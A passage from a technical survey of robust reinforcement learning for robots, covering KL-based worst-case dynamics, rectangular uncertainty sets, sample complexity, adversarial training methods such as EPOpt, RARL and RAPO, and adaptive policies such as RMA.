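The inner minimum takes the most computation. With a thousand possible next states, it requires searching over a thousand probabilities for every state and action in every sweep. For a KL ball of radius δ, searching over one positive number λ gives the same answer.

For any λ, define a tilted distribution that multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that is larger for worse outcomes:

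$$q_\lambda(s')=\frac{p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}}{Z_\lambda},\qquad Z_\lambda=\sum_{s'}p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$$

KL distance is never negative. Writing out the distance from any candidate *q* to the tilted distribution gives

$$0\le \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\lambda)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\frac{\mathbb E_q[V]}{\lambda}+\ln Z_\lambda$$

Every *q* in the ball has KL(q‖p) ≤ δ, so rearranging gives

$$\mathbb E_q[V]\ge-\lambda\ln Z_\lambda-\lambda\delta$$

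The right-hand side does not contain *q*, so it is a lower bound for every distribution in the ball. If λ puts the tilted distribution exactly on the edge of the ball, that distribution reaches the bound. Therefore

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\le\delta}\mathbb E_q[V]=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\ln\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\delta\Big\}$$

In the stumbling example with δ = 0.05, λ = 5 gives 7.28, λ = 20 gives 7.74, and the best choice, about 11.7, gives 7.93. A program that stops searching early underestimates the worst-case value, which is the safe direction. When δ reaches ln(1/0.1), about 2.3, the adversary can make the stumble certain. The best result then comes in the limit as λ approaches zero, and the worst-case value is 0.

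Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the worst case for the other two distances to a similar search over one number. For chi-square, that number is the level at which high values are capped, and the worst case is the mean of the capped values minus √(σ × their variance), where σ is the radius. The example needs no cap. Its mean and variance are both 9 and σ is 0.11, so the worst case is 9 − √(0.11 × 9), or about 8.

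For some sets, even the one-number search is unnecessary. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) studies sets that limit how much the probabilities can change. The worst case is then the nominal expectation minus a penalty proportional to the spread of the next-state values. In the example, the probabilities may change by 0.2 in total and half the spread is 5, so the penalty is 1 and the result is again 8. This shortcut ignores the rule that probabilities cannot be negative, so the set may include impossible models and make the policy more cautious than necessary. But a robust update needs only about as much computation as an ordinary one, and in the paper's experiments it was about 100 times faster than earlier robust methods of the same type.

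### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation finds the worst case separately for each state and action. This is valid only if a single model in the set can combine all of these worst cases. Sets with this property are called (s,a)-rectangular, by analogy with a rectangle, where any horizontal coordinate within range can be paired with any vertical one.

Physical parameters usually violate this condition because they affect many states at once. For example, a robot might push a box across a floor and then let it slide to a stop on a mark. On a rough floor, pushing earns 4 points and stopping earns 10. On a slippery floor these rewards are reversed, so the total is 14 on either floor. A rectangular adversary makes the floor rough during the push and slippery during the stop, which lowers the total to 8, a result neither floor would produce.

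Planners accept this distortion because the exact problem can be intractable. Grand-Clément presents a proof by Goh and colleagues that calculating the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The proof uses a map of places joined by one-way roads. A robot earns one point whenever it is at home, and an adversary who wants to keep it away sets the probability of taking each road. The only constraint is that the probabilities must add up to 1 across the roads into each place and across the roads out of it. The average time between visits home then cannot exceed the number of places. The return falls to the lowest value this permits only if some round trip visits every place exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-hard, so calculating the worst-case return is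 at least as hard. A rectangular set would not allow the constraint on incoming roads, because it links the probabilities at different places.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that finding a nearly optimal memoryless policy can be NP-hard even when the set is a finite list of complete simulators. Finding the worst case for a given policy is easy with such a list, since it takes only one evaluation per simulator. For example, a list with loads of 0, 1, 2 and 3 kg takes four evaluations.

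They also correct a claim made in earlier papers, including one of their own, that gradient descent on the worst-case cost always gets close to the best policy. Their counterexample has three states, two actions and two possible dynamics. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, but every small change to the first makes it worse, so gradient descent that starts at the first policy never reaches the second. This can happen when two dynamics are equally bad for the current policy and require opposite corrections. The result removes a guarantee that gradient methods had seemed to have, though it doesn't show that they usually fail on robots.

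### Why a payload does not fit

A payload stays the same throughout an episode. Under a rectangular set, however, the adversary can attach 3 kg in one state and nothing in another, and a walking robot is in a different state at almost every time step. The policy therefore prepares for a load that may change 50 times a second. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) attributes the very conservative policies that rectangular sets produce to such drastic changes between time steps.

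Rectangularity also removes any benefit from learning about the robot during use. Grand-Clément proves that with an (s,a)-rectangular set, a policy without memory is optimal and the worst case is the same whether the dynamics are fixed or can change at every step.

A small example of his shows how much memory can help when the dynamics are fixed. At every second step, a robot chooses between two actions. One leads to a state worth 1 point and the other to a state worth nothing, but the robot doesn't know which is which. The best policy without memory is to toss a coin every time, which earns a discounted return of 24.9 when γ is 0.99. With memory, the robot can toss a coin once, see the result and choose correctly from then on, which earns 49.3 out of a possible 49.7. If an adversary can swap the two actions between visits, the first result doesn't help the robot predict the next one, and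 tossing a coin every time is again the best policy.

The dynamics a robot faces are also not chosen to defeat its policy. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in wind that is uncertain but does not depend on how the drone flies. Several policies can tie in the worst case but perform differently under other dynamics in the set. In the paper's two-state example, one action is always twice as likely as the other to reach the rewarding state, but both probabilities are zero in the worst case, so worst-case planning does not favour the better action. The paper's method breaks such ties in favour of a policy that no other policy matches or beats across the whole set. This takes little extra computation, but it cannot help when the only policy that is optimal in the worst case is overcautious.

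### Looser forms of rectangularity

In an s-rectangular set, the adversary still treats each state separately but must choose one rule for all the actions in that state. In the two-action example, an (s,a)-rectangular adversary could make both actions lead to the worthless state, but an s-rectangular adversary has to leave one of them good, so a coin toss secures half the points. This is closer to real friction, which at any moment is the same for every command the robot might give. But the set still lets friction change when the robot moves to the next state, and the best policy may need to choose its actions at random. Robust value iteration still works if the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) develops efficient solution methods. Kitamura and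 colleagues conjecture that gradient descent always finds the best policy for s-rectangular sets, but they describe this as an open problem.

Goyal and Grand-Clement link the states themselves. In their model, the next-state distribution is a mixture of a small number of shared factors:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s')$$

Each factor *wᵢ* is a distribution over next states, and the weights *uᵢ* are known. The adversary chooses each factor from its own set, independently of the others, but a change to one factor affects every state that uses it. Robust value iteration solves this problem too, and some optimal policy is deterministic. In two numerical examples, the resulting policies outperformed s-rectangular ones both in the worst case and under the nominal model. Kitamura and colleagues show that gradient descent is also reliable for these sets if every state has some chance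 of being the starting state.

The factor model probably suits robots less well than it suits problems with a few broad categories of outcome. Each factor gives the same distribution of next states wherever the robot starts, so skids in two corners of a room need separate factors because they end in different places. With one factor for every state and action, the model can represent any dynamics, but choosing those factors independently makes it (s,a)-rectangular again. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) confirms that sets built from shared physical parameters generally fail the factor condition too.

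Other recent work drops rectangularity altogether. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example of a non-rectangular set in which a single budget limits the total deviation across all states. An adversary that uses some of this budget to make turns slippery has less left to disturb straight walking.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that the smallest rectangular set around a linked one can have a larger volume by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of states. The volume of a cube relative to the sphere inside it grows similarly with dimension, and in ten dimensions the cube's volume is about 400 times the sphere's. This ratio exaggerates the loss of performance, because the adversary uses only one point of the set, and the cube's corners are about 3.2 times as far from the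 centre as the sphere's surface.

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* takes the approach closest to robotics. Its adversary controls a vector of physical parameters and can change it only by a limited amount per step. If the limit is zero, the parameters stay constant during an episode, as with a fixed payload. Three versions of the method differ in how much information the policy receives. In tests on robots simulated with the physics engine MuJoCo, they produced policies that were robust without being overly conservative.

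### How much data robustness needs

If the nominal model itself comes from samples, a robust planner might seem to need more of them than an ordinary one. Shi and colleagues found that this depends on the distance. They assume *S* states, *A* actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a simulator that can supply random next states for any state and action under the nominal dynamics. They then count the samples necessary to get within ε of the best possible worst-case value. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and taking γ = 0.99 for the comparison, the results are:

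| Objective | Samples needed | Compared with ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return | SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) | 1 |
| Worst case, total variation radius σ = 0.1 | SA / ((1−γ)²σε²) | One tenth |
| Worst case, chi-square radius σ = 1 | SA / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 100 times |

Under total variation, robustness never increases the order of the number of samples needed. At each step, the adversary can send the robot to the worst state with probability σ, which limits how much a good position can be worth. The values of the best and worst states can therefore differ by at most 1/(1 − γ(1−σ)), which is about 9 here, compared with 100 in ordinary planning. This smaller range saves samples because errors in the estimated probabilities have less effect on the computed values.

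But the saving comes from solving a problem with a shorter effective horizon. For a robot that takes 50 steps a second, a radius of σ = 0.1 means planning for a disaster that arrives after a fifth of a second on average. A useful total variation radius for such a robot would have to be far smaller, and the saving disappears when σ falls below 1−γ.

Chi-square sets require many samples because they magnify rare events. Suppose the nominal chance of a fall is 1%, staying upright is worth 10 and falling is worth 0. The chance of a fall lowers the ordinary expected value by only 0.1, but with a radius of 1 the adversary can raise that chance to about 11%, which lowers the worst-case expected value by 1.1. With 100 samples, there is a 37% chance of observing no falls, in which case the planner would estimate the worst case as 10.

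*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of samples needed with KL sets in terms of *p*, the smallest positive probability in the nominal model. When the radius is below both (1−γ)² and *p*, robust learning needs about as many samples as ordinary learning. For larger radii it can need more, and the upper and lower bounds do not always match. Once the radius reaches ln(1/*p*), the adversary can make any possible outcome certain, so the exact probabilities no longer matter. The planner then only needs to see every possible outcome at least once, which takes about SA/*p* samples.

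*Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the theory to s-rectangular sets, with the best possible dependence on *S*, *A* and ε. The obstacle for robots is the size of *S*, the number of states. Dividing each of the 45 inputs to Naik and colleagues' walking policy into just two levels would give about 35 trillion states. Deep-learning methods such as RAPO therefore approximate the worst case instead of calculating it for every state.

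### Choosing the radius

For a parameter perturbation, engineers can calculate the radius from the range of conditions they expect. For example, they can simulate the robot with no load and with a 3 kg load, then measure how far apart the next-state distributions are. In the discrete-time version of its model, *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* treats a change in the dynamics as a shift in the mean of a normal distribution. If the shift is measured in standard deviations, the KL divergence is half its square. If the load changes the robot's speed after one step by 0.03 m/s and the standard deviation is 0.1 m/s, the shift is 0.3 standard deviations and the necessary radius is 0.3²/2 = 0.045.

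The same load needs a radius of 4.5 if the random variation is only 0.01 m/s, and no finite radius is enough in a simulator without randomness. The required KL radius therefore depends as much on the simulator's noise as on the load. Limits on the mass itself, and on how quickly it can change, are easier to interpret and exclude physically impossible dynamics, but the simple Bellman equation no longer applies.

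When the radius accounts for identification error, it should shrink as data accumulate. If a robot stumbled in about 10% of 35 trials, the 95% margin of error on that rate is roughly 0.10, the total variation radius in the earlier example. With 3,500 trials, it would be roughly 0.01. These margins apply to a single state and action. A guarantee for the whole policy needs wider margins, so that all the estimates are likely to be within them at once. In linear control, researchers construct confidence sets for the whole model.

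General guarantees can require impractical amounts of data. In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, Derman and Mannor (2020) consider dynamics that vary randomly between episodes and put a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of estimated models. They prove that, with a suitable radius, the worst-case value over the ball is a lower bound on average performance at any chosen confidence level. But with *S* states and *A* actions, the radius shrinks only as *n* to the power −1/(*SA*) when *SA* is greater than two, where *n* is the number of observations. With ten states and two actions, halving the radius takes about a million times as much data. A model with a few physical parameters avoids this problem, as long as its form is right.

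For structural mismatch, the radius has to come from measurements on the real robot. Engineers can fit the simulator as well as possible, compare its predictions with held-out recordings, and base the radius on the remaining errors. A Wasserstein distance is the natural choice because the real outcome may have zero probability under the simulator. The radius should also vary with the state and action. The lagging motor's error, for example, grows with the speed of the movement, so a single radius large enough for fast movements would make the robot needlessly cautious in slow ones.

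Rectangular sets suit the error from a lagging motor better than they suit a payload. The motor's response depends on earlier commands as well as the current one, so the robot can behave differently on two visits to apparently the same state. Grand-Clément's result on changing dynamics covers this case because his adversary can use the entire history when choosing the next distribution. The guarantee holds as long as the error stays within the radius at each step, including in movements the engineers never recorded.

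## Adversarial and risk-averse training

A walking robot has too many states for robust value iteration, so deep reinforcement learning methods approximate the search for the worst dynamics. EPOpt trains on the worst simulated episodes. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains an opponent that pushes the robot, and uncertainty-set regularization penalizes actions whose value is sensitive to model errors. These methods differ in how much weight they give to unlikely dynamics.

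### One payload, three objectives

Suppose a robot arm must hold up a payload with a force chosen in advance. The payload is 1 kg with probability 0.9 and 5 kg with probability 0.1. The loss is the squared difference between the payload's mass and the mass the force would support.

| What the engineers minimize | Chosen force (kg supported) | Loss at 1 kg | Loss at 5 kg | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
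| Average loss | 1.4 | 0.16 | 12.96 | 1.44 |
| Average over the worst half of outcomes | 1.8 | 0.64 | 10.24 | 1.60 |
| Worst-case loss | 3.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The force with the lowest average squared loss matches the mean payload, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. The worst half of outcomes includes every 5 kg case and enough 1 kg cases to make up 50%. Heavy payloads are a fifth of that half, so the force that minimizes its average loss is 1.8. The worst-case force is 3, midway between the two payloads. It is conservative, and its loss on the common 1 kg payload is 25 times that of the average-case force.

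If the heavy payload appeared once in a million lifts, the worst-case force would still be 3.0, but the worst-half force would be almost exactly 1. However, a tail objective can quickly turn into a worst-case one as the tail narrows. In the original example, minimizing loss over the worst fifth of outcomes already gives 3.0.

### Training on the worst simulators

The average over the worst fraction of outcomes is called the conditional value at risk. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, applied it to randomized simulators. Their objective is

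$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\xi}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\;\big|\;J(\pi,\xi)\le q_\varepsilon(\pi)\big]$$

where q_ε(π) is the return that policy π fails to exceed in a fraction ε of the simulators. With ε = 1 this is ordinary domain randomization, and as ε approaches zero it becomes worst-case training. For ε = 0.1, the program repeats three steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of physical parameters and run one episode with each.
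2. Rank the episodes by return and keep the worst 24.
3. Update the policy using only those 24.

Training became unstable when Rajeswaran and colleagues used only the worst episodes from the start, probably because an untrained policy's worst episodes contain little behavior worth reinforcing. They therefore used all the episodes for the first 100 updates and only the worst ones for the next 100.

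The policies were tested on a simulated one-legged hopper with varying torso mass (0.5 to 1.5 times the average), friction, joint damping and joint inertia.

| Training | Mean return | 25th percentile | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1710 | 646 | 414 |
| All episodes (ε = 1) | 3224 | 1928 | 1354 |
| Worst tenth (ε = 0.1) | 3063 | 3223 | 2848 |
| Worst twentieth (ε = 0.05) | 2889 | 2841 | 2633 |

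A return above about 2500 means the hopper finished without falling. The policy trained on all episodes therefore fell in more than a quarter of the tests, while the one trained on the worst tenth of episodes fell in less than a tenth. Training on the worst tenth lowered the mean return by only 5%. All three figures were lower when the policy was trained on the worst twentieth instead, perhaps because 12 episodes per update are too few.

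The selection is also noisy. The objective ranks simulators by expected return, but the program has only one episode from each. It can therefore select a hopper with easy parameters and an unlucky start over one with difficult parameters.

EPOpt suits payloads better than a rectangular uncertainty set does, because it holds the parameters fixed throughout each episode. It can also help somewhat with parameters that did not vary during training. In one test, a policy trained with a single torso mass still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower range than when the mass varied during training.

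### An opponent that pushes the robot

EPOpt needs a list of uncertain parameters, but Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) argue in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can list every way a simulator might differ from reality. They instead represent the differences as extra forces on the robot.

Adding a payload of mass Δm to a body has exactly the same effect as applying the force Δm(g − a), where g is gravitational acceleration and a is the body's own acceleration. A 3 kg payload pushes a standing robot down with 29 newtons, and with 44 newtons while the body accelerates upward at 5 m/s². An adversary that can apply such forces to the body can reproduce the payload's effect.

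The idea comes from H∞ control, a branch of control engineering that limits how strongly the worst disturbance can affect a system. A model error acts like a disturbance that depends on the robot's own motion. Suppose a disturbance of size 1 causes a deviation of at most 4, and the model error turns a deviation of size 1 into a new disturbance of at most 0.2. Each pass through this feedback loop then multiplies the disturbance by at most 0.8, so it dies out. The small gain theorem, which Moos and colleagues give for linear systems, guarantees stability when the product of the two factors is below 1.

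Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, or RARL, replaces this calculation with a game between two neural networks. The protagonist controls the robot's joints. The adversary applies forces at points chosen by the engineers, and its reward is the negative of the protagonist's. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the protagonist for a set number of updates.
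2. Hold the protagonist fixed and train the adversary for a set number of updates.

If the adversary never changed, the protagonist could learn to resist only its pattern of pushes. The engineers also limit the size of the adversary's forces. Pinto and colleagues compare this limit to the fraction ε in EPOpt, since a stronger adversary steers training towards worse outcomes.

In a task where a cart balances a pole, the adversary learned to push a tilted pole further over. When the pole was upright and the cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up more and risked running off its track.

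For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies from different random initializations. RARL policies handled changes in mass and friction better than ordinary ones, although both had been trained with mass and friction fixed. The RARL policies showed little sign of conservatism. Without disturbances, the best RARL policy for a two-legged walker earned a reward of 5854, against 5418 for the best ordinary policy, and the two methods were nearly equal on the hopper. All the tests were in simulation.

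### Unstable games

Two-player training can cycle. Suppose an adversary chooses the payload in the earlier example, and each side trains until it can't improve further. Against a 5 kg payload, the policy learns a force of 5. The adversary switches to 1 kg, the policy learns a force of 1, and the adversary switches back. Every switch causes a loss of 16, although a constant force of 3 would limit the loss to 4. Short training phases keep the force near 3, because the adversary switches payloads as soon as the force passes that value.

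*Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a different problem, in which RARL's adversary can learn faster than the protagonist and its disturbances then become so aggressive that they destabilize training. A robot that is knocked over at every attempt, for example, never receives the reward for walking. Researchers have added stability conditions from control theory to prevent this, but these require more tuning and computation. Others limit how much the adversary can disrupt training by letting it alter only the robot's own commands, but such an adversary can imitate a weak motor much more easily than a slippery floor.

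Another remedy is to train against several adversaries. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) tested finished policies by training a new adversary against each one. Ordinary RARL policies coped fairly well with random noise in their commands, but policies trained against a group did better against the new adversaries. The method updates only the most harmful members of the group. Updating all of them produced a policy that performed badly even against the worst adversary in its own group, so the number of adversaries alone does not explain the improvement.

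### Robustness to what the adversary can do

Moos and colleagues point out that robustness extends only to the variations that the adversary controls. Pinto and colleagues' results suggest that robustness can extend beyond those variations. Their adversaries could push the hopper and the walker only on the feet, yet the policies also coped better with a heavier or lighter torso.

*Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) reports a narrower benefit from adversarial training. One robot arm tried to pick up a block while a second arm interfered, for example by pushing the block off the table. Against a trained opponent, the adversarially trained policy succeeded about 50% of the time and an ordinary policy about 30%, but the two performed about equally well when the second arm moved at random. The adversarially trained policy sometimes pushed the opponent's gripper out of the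 way, which would not help it pick up an unexpectedly heavy block.

An adversary can also have too much freedom: RARL's disturbance can change at every step, as with a rectangular uncertainty set, even when the real error is a constant payload.

### Penalizing sensitivity to the model

Uncertainty-set regularization trains a robust policy without an opponent. Zhang and colleagues use the fact that a small change in the model's parameters changes the value of the next state almost proportionally. If the value changes by 3 per unit of one parameter and by 4 per unit of another, its steepest rate of change is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The worst combined parameter change of size 0.1 then lowers the value by about 0.5, and training can subtract that amount directly.

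For random dynamics, the value Q of action *a* in state *s* becomes

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\bar w}[V(s')]-\alpha\int\big\|\nabla_w P(s'\mid s,a;\bar w)\,V(s')\big\|\,ds'$$

where w̄ is the nominal parameter vector and α sets the size of the allowed change. The formula is more cautious than a single wrong parameter vector would require, because it measures the worst direction of change separately for each possible next state and then adds up the results.

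In practice, Zhang and colleagues place a normal distribution around each recorded next state and treat its mean as the uncertain parameter, instead of differentiating the simulator with respect to mass or friction. The penalty therefore protects against small shifts in the next state, whatever their cause. This makes the method easy to add to existing programs, but it does not account for the consistent way a payload shifts every step.

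The shape of the uncertainty set also matters. A fixed shape allows equal changes in every direction, while the learned shape allows larger changes in the parameters measured to have a stronger effect on the value. In the paper's example, a particle moves towards a target, and the effects of friction along the two axes on its value have a ratio of 0.8 to 0.6. The set changes from a circle to an ellipse with the same ratio.

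Zhang and colleagues trained policies without perturbations, then varied one physical parameter at a time and averaged the returns over a range of values. For a simulated four-legged walker with varying friction, the learned set raised the average return from 684 to 970, but for a two-legged robot that had to stand with varying joint damping, the average fell from 607 to 515. The learned set also performed best in further tests where a parameter drifted randomly during the episode. These tests most closely match parameters that fluctuate in use.

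### RAPO

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) introduces RAPO, which calculates a worst case for each step and also favors simulators that harm the policy's performance. RAPO uses the KL formula to reduce the search over distributions to a search over one number, λ. The best λ depends on the state and action, and solving for it at every pair would be slow, so a neural network called AdvNet predicts 1/λ. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on bad outcomes.

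Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the current policy in the nominal simulator and record what happens.
2. For each recorded state and action, draw *m* next states from a collection of *K* simulators with different physical parameters. A second network, the critic, estimates their values.
3. Let AdvNet predict λ, correct the prediction so that the shift in probabilities respects the KL budget δ, and calculate the worst-case value.
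4. Update AdvNet, the critic and the policy. The policy update uses PPO, a standard training algorithm.
5. Give each simulator a new weight according to how much it harms the current policy.

The worst-case target for the critic is

$$y=r+\gamma\Big[-\lambda\ln\Big(\tfrac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-V(s'_i)/\lambda}\Big)-\lambda\delta\Big]$$

The prediction does not have to be exact, because the bracket changes little near the best λ. In the stumbling example, using λ = 20 instead of 11.7 lowered the result only from 7.93 to 7.74. Kim and Sreenath prove that the loss grows with the square of the error in 1/λ. The paper's main text subtracts λδ, but the detailed algorithm in the appendix leaves it out. An implementation that follows the appendix would give about 8.5 in the stumbling example, which is less cautious.

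For step 5, the program applies every simulator to a sample of recorded states and actions and averages the critic's values of the resulting states. If hₖ is this average for simulator *k* and ρₖ its original weight, the new weight, before rescaling so that all the weights add up to 1, is

$$\rho_k\,\exp(-\beta h_k)$$

The program raises β until the KL divergence of the new weights from the original weights reaches a chosen limit. In the earlier example, with one simulator for each payload, a limit of 0.044 would raise the heavy payload's weight from 0.1 to 0.2. The best force would then be 1.8, the same as under the worst-half objective.

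Kim and Sreenath write that RAPO's robustness extends beyond the simulators in the collection. Its worst-case calculation cannot guarantee this, because a KL set excludes any next state that none of those simulators produces. Good results outside the training range must therefore come from the policy's ability to generalize.

Kim and Sreenath scaled the mass, inertia, friction and motor torque of Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal in steps of 0.1, with five training runs per setting. The training range was 0.8 to 1.2. Within that range, RAPO performed about as well as PPO. Outside it, RAPO's returns fell only modestly, while PPO's collapsed. Domain randomization delayed the decline, RARL was unstable and EPOpt was cautious.

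These sweeps changed one parameter at a time, so they did not test a robot that is both heavy and weak. The upper half of the friction sweep also tests little. The curves are flat from 1.0 upward because extra friction makes no difference to a foot that already grips.

Removing either AdvNet or the simulator weights reduced robustness, and removing both reduced it most. Without AdvNet, the program searched for λ directly and did worse. This is surprising, since ten halvings shrink the search interval by a factor of about 1,000. AdvNet's advantage may therefore come from something other than a more accurate λ. The number of simulators mattered less. Performance improved up to about 16 simulators and then changed little.

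In the harder test, a simulated quadrotor had to move a payload on a flexible cable along a set path. Training used payloads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The out-of-distribution test used a 0.5 kg payload, nearly twice the weight of the 0.28 kg drone, and a 1 m cable. It also doubled the range of random forces and torques.

| Method | Error in training conditions (cm) | Error out of distribution (cm) | Crashes out of distribution |
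|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| PPO with domain randomization | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| RARL | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |

Unlike EPOpt and RARL, RAPO did not lose accuracy in training conditions. The errors exclude flights that crashed, which probably understates the error of the methods that crashed most, so RAPO's advantage in accuracy may be larger than it looks.

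The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath count a flight as a crash if the drone comes within 5 cm of the ground, tilts by more than 60 degrees or strays more than 1 m from its path. They report 20 episodes for the crash rates and 10 trials for the errors. Crash rates from 20 episodes must be multiples of 5%, so the reported 12% and 16% cannot come from 20 episodes, and the appendix gives no other count. If RAPO was tested on 20 episodes, a method with a true crash rate of 12% would still have about a one in thirteen chance of completing the same test without a crash. The crash rates show a clear advantage over PPO but not over domain randomization.

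### Raising the robustness budget gradually

A large uncertainty set can prevent a policy from learning. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) starts with a small KL budget and raises it automatically as training progresses.

Their rule uses λ as a price. In the KL formula, raising the budget δ by a small amount lowers the worst-case value by about λ times that amount. In the stumbling example λ is 11.7, so raising δ from 0.05 to 0.06 costs about 0.11. After each round of training, the program sets

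$$\delta_{\text{new}}=\delta+c\Big[2\alpha(\delta_{\text{target}}-\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\lambda\Big]$$

where λ̄ is the average price over recent states and actions, *c* is a step size and α sets how strongly the target attracts the budget. When extra robustness is expensive, the budget grows slowly or shrinks.

The rule has two drawbacks. First, the budget stops changing when the two terms in the bracket balance, which happens below the target unless the price is zero. Second, the price is highest when the budget is smallest. In the stumbling example, it is nearly 100 at δ = 0.0005, so a curriculum that starts close to zero could stay there unless α is large.

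In simulation, Satheesh and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.1% in return under perturbations. Their results for Walker2d with PPO also show how badly a fixed budget can do:

| Random change in physical parameters | No robustness | Fixed large budget | Gradually raised budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1624.5 | 477.1 | 2014.5 |
| Up to 50% | 610.7 | 293.1 | 635.9 |

Training with a fixed budget performed worse than training without any robustness method, even when the parameters changed by up to 50%, so it reduced ordinary performance without adding protection. The gradual budget's advantage over plain PPO nearly disappeared under changes that large. The paper's domain randomization baseline appears to vary the budget instead of the physics, so the comparison does not show whether the gradual budget beats ordinary domain randomization.

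### Results on real robots

Zhang and colleagues tested their learned uncertainty set on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, with 50 trials per method. They trained every policy in a single nominal simulator and ran it on the robot without further training. For standing, the regularized policy performed as well as in simulation, while the robot failed to stand up under the ordinary policy. For walking, the robot hardly moved its legs under the ordinary policy. With the regularized policy, it bent and moved all four legs and reached a higher speed, but still performed much worse than in simulation. Zhang and colleagues partly blame this gap on noisy and delayed estimates of position and velocity, which a penalty on errors in the dynamics does not directly address.

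*LiRA* (2024) avoids the simulator by training a walking robot and its adversary on real data. The robot learned over 160 episodes of up to 30 seconds, or about 80 minutes. The program automatically kept the adversary's disturbances at the level of ordinary noise for the first half of training, while the robot was presumably learning the basic dynamics, and strengthened them later. Tests with simulated pushes showed that the robot had learned to relax its joints and walk in the direction of a large push instead of resisting it.

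## Policies that adapt while the robot runs

Randomized, worst-case and adversarial training usually produce a single policy that compromises across all floors and loads. In the earlier friction example, a policy that could detect the friction would earn almost twice the average reward of the best fixed speed. A robot has no friction sensor, but its recent motion contains evidence about friction. If a foot slides further than the command should have moved it, the floor is probably slippery. Adaptive policies use such evidence to infer the current dynamics and adjust within seconds, without further training.

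### A policy that takes physical parameters as input

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, divided the problem between two neural networks. The first, a universal policy, receives the state and the physical parameters ξ and outputs a command. It trains in simulators with randomly drawn parameters, as in domain randomization, except that the program supplies the drawn values as an input. The second network, φ, estimates those values from a history *h* of the last three time steps. Three is the minimum for a system whose commands change its acceleration, because calculating an acceleration takes three positions. The estimator learns by minimizing its squared error:

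$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_i\big\|\phi(h_i)-\xi_i\big\|^2$$

The first version did much worse than the universal policy with the true parameters. The estimator had trained only on motion from a policy that received correct values. Once it made an error, the policy moved the robot in ways that were missing from the estimator's training data, which made the next estimate worse. Yu and colleagues therefore ran the policy on the estimator's output, recorded the resulting motion with the true parameters, and retrained the estimator on this data. After three to five rounds, the estimator and policy together performed almost as well as the policy with the true parameters.

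In one test, a simulated one-legged hopper crossed a track whose friction coefficient was 0.9 except between 20 and 30 metres. The estimator detected the change, although friction had never varied within a training run. The hopper did better than one whose policy always assumed 0.9.

In another test, a cart had to swing up poles longer and heavier than any in training. The policy performed better with the estimated parameters than with the true ones, which it had never trained on. Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimator in effect switched between behaviours the policy had already learned. All of these tests were in simulation, with at most four unknown quantities.

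### Rapid motor adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used a related method on a real four-legged robot. Rapid motor adaptation replaces the parameter estimates with a short vector whose meaning emerges during training. It is a form of teacher-student training. The teacher uses privileged information, meaning quantities such as true friction that are known in simulation but that the robot cannot measure. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output from sensor data alone. The method has four steps:

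1. An encoder network *E* compresses 17 privileged numbers *e* into a vector of eight, *z* = *E*(*e*). The 17 numbers are the mass and its position (3), the strength of each motor (12), the friction and the local terrain height.
2. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together. The policy receives 30 sensor readings, its previous command and *z*. Return is the only objective, so *z* comes to hold whatever helps the robot walk.
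3. The student φ learns to predict *z* from the last 50 states *x* and actions *a*, which cover half a second. Its loss is

$$\big\|\phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\,a_{t-50:t-1})-E(e_t)\big\|^2$$

4. On the robot, the student replaces the encoder. The policy issues 100 commands a second, and the student updates the vector about 10 times a second.

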